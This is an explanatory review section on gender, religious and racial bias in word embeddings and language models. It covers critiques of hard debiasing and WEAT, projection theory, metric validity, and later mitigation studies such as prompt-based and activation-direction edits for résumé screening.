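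In the *New York Times*, words for terrorism were closer to words for Islam than to words for Christianity throughout 1988 to 2005. The gap grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after 11 September 2001. Its overall size depends partly on the choice of words. The Islam list includes *emir*, *sultan*, *sheik* and *ayatollah*, which often appear in reports on foreign politics, whereas the Christianity list has words such as *baptism* and *resurrection*. The terrorism list also contains general words for conflict, such as *war*, *military* and *soldier*. The lists stayed the same over time, so the increases after the attacks are more informative, but they may reflect news coverage of the attackers as well as attitudes to Muslims in general.

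### Word frequency

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues later found that a word's frequency can affect its bias score regardless of context. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), they shuffled the words of English Wikipedia and trained new embeddings on the result. Shuffling removes every real association between words but leaves their frequencies unchanged. Frequent words still scored as male-biased with both word2vec and GloVe. This is likely because *he* occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and *she* only 3.5 million times, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency together.

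Valentini and colleagues used cosines, but these give nearly the same ranking as the relative norm difference. Their result could also explain why balanced occupations lean towards men. It could affect the trends too. If *she* became more common relative to *he* in American books, neutral words would seem to move towards women even if writers described women as before. The break in adjectives is less likely to be affected, because a shift that is equal for all adjectives doesn't change correlations. Garg and colleagues included word counts in their regressions on the 230 adjectives and found that the counts had no significant effect. They reported no such control for the competence words or surnames.

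The results on Asian surnames may be the most vulnerable to distortion by word frequency. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) measured how close Black names were to unpleasant words in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. These WEAT scores had a correlation of 0.23 with implicit bias, but it fell to 0.06 and lost significance once the researchers took account of how common Black names were in each area's tweets. The same happened with four other measures, including residential segregation. Positive words are more common than negative ones in English, so rare names end up near negative words simply because both are rare.

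Asian surnames were probably much rarer than White ones in the American books of 1910, and became more common as immigration grew. The change in frequency alone could have moved their vectors away from words such as *monstrous*. The Princeton surveys suggest that attitudes did change, but they don't rule out a frequency effect, which could shift the surnames' association with negative traits in the same direction. A new analysis that controls for surname frequency would show how much of the change remains.

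### Word lists

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 studies of bias, including the 2018 paper, and tested how well pairs of lists separate the groups they represent. On a scale from 0 to 1, one pair of lists for women and men scored 0.909. Surname lists for Black and White Americans scored 0.050, which supports the 2018 decision not to compare them. The Asian and Chinese surname lists scored only 0.110, so results for "Asian" names largely reflect Chinese names.

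Antoniak and Mimno also compared several published lists of words for women in embeddings of book reviews. With some lists, the words for women were closer to unpleasant words in one genre than in another, while other lists showed little difference. This dependence on the choice of list matters most for the competence, appearance and terrorism findings, which rely on lists that Zou's team assembled or took from websites. The adjectives with human ratings have firmer support. Antoniak and Mimno also found that changing how words are paired can alter the results of principal component analysis. That affects the 2016 gender direction but not the 2018 score, which averages each list without pairing the words.

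### Later histories

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, studied 14 groups from 1800 to 1999 using 850 billion words of Google Books. They represented groups by labels such as *Europeans* and *Caucasians* instead of surnames, which let them include Black people. They also ranked about 600 traits and 14,000 other words without first choosing topics such as competence.

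At least half of each group's top words changed from one decade to the next, yet the average positivity of those words generally stayed stable. This agrees with the 2018 finding that the content of stereotypes changes, but the differences between the lists for 1910, 1950 and 1990 are less remarkable if heavy turnover is normal. The stable positivity also casts doubt on the idea that newer stereotypes are kinder. *Passive* and *inhibited* are milder than *barbaric*, but still unflattering. Charlesworth and colleagues found similar results in the smaller Corpus of Historical American English. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* extended the approach to dozens of stigmatized groups and also emphasised persistence. These studies also rely on word embeddings, so word frequency may affect their results.

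Garg and colleagues had suggested studying the dehumanization of minorities, and *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* did this for LGBTQ people in the *New York Times*. The words nearest to LGBTQ terms included *promiscuity* and *bestiality* in 1986, and *equality* and *couples* in 2015. Most earlier studies, like the 2018 paper, scored each group separately and so could not describe stereotypes specific to groups such as Asian women. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* addressed this gap.

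Recent work has mostly applied the method to new places. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) applies historical embeddings to Japan. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, an older workshop paper that appeared online in January 2026, uses Twitter text to compare countries and American states instead of decades. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) used WEAT on historical Caribbean newspapers and found manual labour closer to women, whereas in modern news it is closer to men. None repeats the 2018 analysis of American books with controls for word frequency.

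## What debiasing left behind, 2019 to 2026

Hard debiasing makes *nurse* exactly as close to *she* as to *he*, but it hardly moves *nurse* away from *receptionist*. In the earlier worked example, their similarity stayed at about 0.998. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this is the normal outcome. They considered the gender direction a good indicator of bias but not the whole of it, because words stereotyped as the same gender also lie close to one another, and still do after debiasing removes that direction.

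The arithmetic supports them. The gender parts of two unit vectors add (w · g)(v · g) to their similarity, a product of two usually small numbers. If two words each have a lean of 0.08, the average for the 2016 occupations, that product is 0.0064. Removing their gender parts and rescaling would then change a similarity of 0.5 to (0.5 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or about 0.497. Most words therefore keep the neighbours they had.

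### Stereotyped words still cluster together

Gonen and Goldberg measured this indirect bias in the debiased Google News embedding that the 2016 team had released. They removed the exempt words, such as *mother*, and used the original embedding to find the 500 words that leaned most towards *she* and the 500 that leaned most towards *he*. A clustering program then split the 1,000 words into two groups based only on how close the words were to each other. The groups matched the *she* and *he* lists for 999 words in the original embedding and 925 in the debiased one, compared with about 500 expected by chance.

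They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words that leaned strongly male or female and had it predict the original lean of 4,000 others. It made about 70 mistakes with the original vectors and 445 with the debiased ones. In another test, they counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the word's original lean.

| Test | Original Google News | After hard debiasing | Standard GloVe | GN-GloVe |
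|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the right cluster | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Held-out words classified correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours' gender | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, for occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The last two columns concern GN-GloVe, an alternative that Kai-Wei Chang, who coauthored the 2016 paper, developed with other colleagues in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018). It changes the training so that gender information collects in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop. GN-GloVe cut the gender lean of neutral words by 35%, but it did no better overall than hard debiasing in these tests.

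Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests on the hard-debiased embedding, using men's and women's first names. The names still differed significantly in their associations with career and family (P reported as 0), mathematics and the arts (P = 0.00016), and science and the arts (P = 0.0467). The last result is borderline, especially as one of three tests. These P values don't measure how much debiasing weakened the associations, which would require effect sizes from before and after.

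The clustering figures probably overstate the remaining stereotypes. The five words leaning most towards *she* include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and the top five for *he* include *training camp*. A program can separate such words by topic, and few people would want debiasing to move *breastfeeding* away from *bra*. Occupations are better evidence, because a job title's neighbours shouldn't depend on who is expected to do the job. The correlation for occupations fell more than the correlation for all words, but only to 0.606.

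Gonen and Goldberg worried about bias in software that isn't given a person's gender. A program trained on biased hiring records could learn to favour some male-associated words on résumés, then extend the preference to similar words. Their tests show that the debiased vectors contain enough information for this, but not that any real program uses it. They still praised the 2016 paper as "extensive, thoughtful, rigorous and well executed" and called its method a perfect solution to the narrower problem of removing the gender direction.

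Adam Kalai, one of Zou's 2016 coauthors, and four others grouped first names by their vectors and searched for words associated with each group in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018). In the hard-debiased embedding, the name groups still differed sharply by gender, but the groups most skewed toward one gender had far fewer significant associations with other words than before debiasing. Chang, another 2016 coauthor, co-wrote the survey *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019), which reports Gonen and Goldberg's criticism without disputing it.

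### What projection provably removes

Subtracting a direction from a vector is a form of projection. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) gave the best defence of it in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proving that, under certain conditions, projection has the same effect as training on text without the bias.

Their proof starts from a table M that records how strongly each word occurs with each other word. Word2vec and GloVe in effect approximate this table by multiplying two sets of vectors, one for words and one for the same words as context. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word w unbiased with respect to a pair (x, y) if its two entries in the table are equal:

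M(w, x) = M(w, y)

*Door*, for instance, is unbiased with respect to *male* and *female* if it occurs equally strongly with both. For a chosen set of such pairs, let B be the space spanned by their differences x − y, which contains every direction one can build by scaling and adding those differences. By the theorem, subtracting the part that lies in B from the vector of each word outside the pairs makes the resulting table unbiased with respect to every chosen pair.

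The proof takes three steps:

1. Each entry M(w, x) is the inner product of w with the context vector of x, written x′. The two entries are therefore equal exactly when w · (x′ − y′) = 0.
2. If every context vector is the same multiple λ of its word vector, then w · (x′ − y′) = λ w · (x − y).
3. Subtracting the part in B leaves w at right angles to every x − y, so both sides are zero.

The theorem assumes that the vectors reproduce the table exactly and that the constant λ exists. Real embeddings, which compress a huge table into a few hundred numbers per word, satisfy these assumptions only approximately.

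The 2016 recipe also departs from the theorem in two ways that its users could change. It rescales all vectors to length one before debiasing, which discards information that the table needs. It also removes only the first principal component of the ten pairs instead of everything they span. Suppose one pair differs by (1, 0, 0) and another by (0.8, 0.6, 0). The first component lies midway between them. Removing it from the word (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) leaves (−0.13, 0.39, 0.6), whose inner products with the two differences are −0.13 and +0.13, so the word now leans in opposite directions on the two pairs. Removing the whole span leaves (0, 0, 0.6), which leans neither way but has lost more of the word's content. The equalising step in hard debiasing hides this problem for the pairs it covers by moving the pairs themselves, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

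Even if applied perfectly, projection would guarantee nothing about pairs other than those chosen. A word that is neutral between *man* and *woman* may still lean towards *policewoman* over *policeman*, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this may explain the gender clusters. The definition of bias also ignores associations with words outside the pairs, so text in which *nurse* occurred equally with *she* and *he*, but constantly with *receptionist* and *caregiver*, would count as unbiased. The proof is therefore compatible with the 2019 experiments, because projection removes direct bias with respect to the chosen pairs, while Gonen and Goldberg measured a different kind of bias.

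Ethayarajh and colleagues were more critical of the 2016 list of exempt words. The extended list includes *wolf cub* and *au lait* but omits *godfather*. In their Wikipedia embedding, debiasing with this list preserved only 16.5% of the appropriate strongly gendered analogies and 80.0% of the biased ones. Their own way of choosing words preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones. Their method takes biased analogies such as doctor–midwife as input, which probably helps it on a test made of analogies, but the gap is large and suggests that the list can do as much damage as the choice of direction.

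### Problems with WEAT

Some of the evidence against debiasing relies on WEAT, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proved is also flawed. Because cosine similarity divides by vector length, which grows with frequency, a word that occurs equally strongly with *x* and *y* can still get a non-zero score if one of the two is more common. This matters less for pairs such as *man* and *woman*, which are about equally frequent in most collections of text, than for lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

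They also showed that the choice of words can determine the test's result. *Door* came out as significantly more male than *curtain* when the attributes were *masculine* and *feminine*, but significantly more female when they were *man* and *woman*. Both effect sizes were 2, the maximum, because a test with one word in each target set always gives 2 or −2. Such a test also has only two possible divisions of the words, so its P value can only be 0 or 0.5. The example is a good reason to avoid tiny word lists, but the usual WEAT lists have eight or more words per set and come from psychology. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering and classification results don't depend on WEAT.

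As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the inner product of a word's vector and the gender direction, without dividing by the vector's length. They could then compare a word's gender association in the embedding with an estimate of its association in the training text. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, training made no difference on average. For 68 stereotyped words, the average association rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. The estimate depends on assumed constants, but it supports the 2016 team's fear that embeddings could amplify bias. This probably happens because embeddings also bring together words that merely share neighbours in the text.

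### Removing more directions

If removing one direction is not enough, the obvious remedy is to remove several. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) tried this in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, using word2vec, GloVe and fastText, an embedding method that also uses parts of words. The first principal component of their gendered pairs accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five together for nearly 80%, and the first ten for over 93%.

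Direct bias fell almost to zero once Kresin and colleagues removed the first component, which is close to automatic. The WEAT scores, which are more informative, fell slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed, and no single component made much difference. The vectors also moved further from their original positions, and words lost more of their old neighbours. Kresin and colleagues concluded that the associations WEAT measures are spread over many dimensions. They rescaled their vectors first, so this isn't a strict test of the theorem, but removing a few more components seems unlikely to satisfy Gonen and Goldberg.

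Removal can also destroy legitimate meaning. In *OSCAR*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) used a program that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Before projection, the program assigned a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies that a woman sold a watch. After projection, the probability was 16%. They proposed rotating the gender and occupation directions until they are at right angles, which separates the two concepts without deleting either. The exempt list in hard debiasing serves a similar purpose, but only for the words on it.

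### Bias in applications

In their abstract, Bolukbasi and colleagues said their embeddings "can be used in applications without amplifying gender bias". In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) examined the separate question of whether a better bias score on an embedding makes the software built on it fairer.

They made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the balance of the training text or by moving word vectors afterwards. They then used the embeddings to train programs that worked out which person a pronoun refers to, or that detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They measured bias in these programs as a gap in accuracy, for example between sentences with a female secretary and sentences with a male one. The embeddings' WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with these gaps. For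 pronouns, the correlation was moderate with word2vec and absent with fastText, and some of the hate-speech correlations were negative.

The team left out hard debiasing because, given Gonen and Goldberg's results, they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the applications. Their study therefore casts doubt on embedding scores as evidence of fairness, but it doesn't show that the 2016 method fails in use. They also accepted WEAT as a good tool for describing human texts, which is closer to how the 2018 paper used its own score.

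Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, found a flaw in the comparison. The WEAT lists covered subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test was about occupations. They took the WEAT words from the application's own test sentences and repeated the analysis with 45 embeddings for each comparison:

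| Application | WEAT with standard gender lists | WEAT with matched words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech against men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The figures are rank correlations across both embedding methods and several accuracy measures. Matching the words made WEAT a good predictor for pronouns but not for hate speech, perhaps because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. The same occupations guided the changes to the embeddings, so the high correlations may not carry over to other words. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program had an accuracy gap of around 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Katô and Miyao warned against using WEAT instead of testing the application.

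*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence in a language model. A score for bias inside the model correlated strongly with bias in its applications when both came from the same dataset, but the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the score came from another dataset. Developers can still easily rely on such scores because *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes WEAT in a software package for measuring bias in language models.

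### Language models

Modern language models compute a new vector for a word in each context, so there is no single table of word vectors to correct. One alternative is to train the model further on balanced text. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, using text in which they had swapped gendered words. In BERT-base, a small model from 2018, their score for bias between *he* and *she* in sentences about professions fell from 1.27 to 0.08. Swapping balances the pronouns directly, so this result doesn't show whether stereotyped words still cluster together.

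Zou turned to language models in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021). The team gave GPT-3, then among the most capable models, the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and collected 100 continuations. Sixty-six contained words related to violence, such as *shooting* or *bomb*, and the count was far lower for other religious groups. The scenes and weapons varied, so the model was not just repeating a few memorised headlines. Counting keywords is a crude measure, and this test used only one opening, but the team also found violent themes in longer stories.

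They also returned to analogies, using the prompt "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to". The model's completion was *terrorist* or a related word 23% of the time. That percentage depends partly on the team's decision to exclude answers that merely named the group, much as the 2016 code had excluded input words.

Abid and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt rather than the model. Putting a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" first reduced the share of violent continuations to an average of 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six best. The share for Christians was 13% to 15%. *Calm* made no significant difference, while *luxurious* worked well but steered the continuations towards money. Abid and colleagues wrote that they used "debias" loosely and that the results were not free of all bias, a more cautious claim than Zou had made for the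 2016 method.

Later work showed how fragile such prompts can be. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

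Karvonen and Marks then returned to the idea of removing a direction. They averaged a model's internal vectors over texts about each group and took the difference between the two averages. After scaling it, they had a direction u of length one for race and another for gender. While the model runs, their method changes each internal vector v at every layer:

new v = v − (v · u − b)u, for each direction u

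Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If b were zero, this would be the 2016 neutralising step without the rescaling. The midpoint matters because setting the component to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The researchers also replaced the names on the résumés with membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mainly White one, such as Georgetown University. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and using directions learned from a separate set of texts greatly reduced this gap too.

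The college test partly addresses Gonen and Goldberg's warning that programs could pick up gender from indirect clues. But it covers only one kind of clue about race, on résumés without detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to make the decisions fair, and accepted that a model might still associate *nurse* with a gender stereotype.
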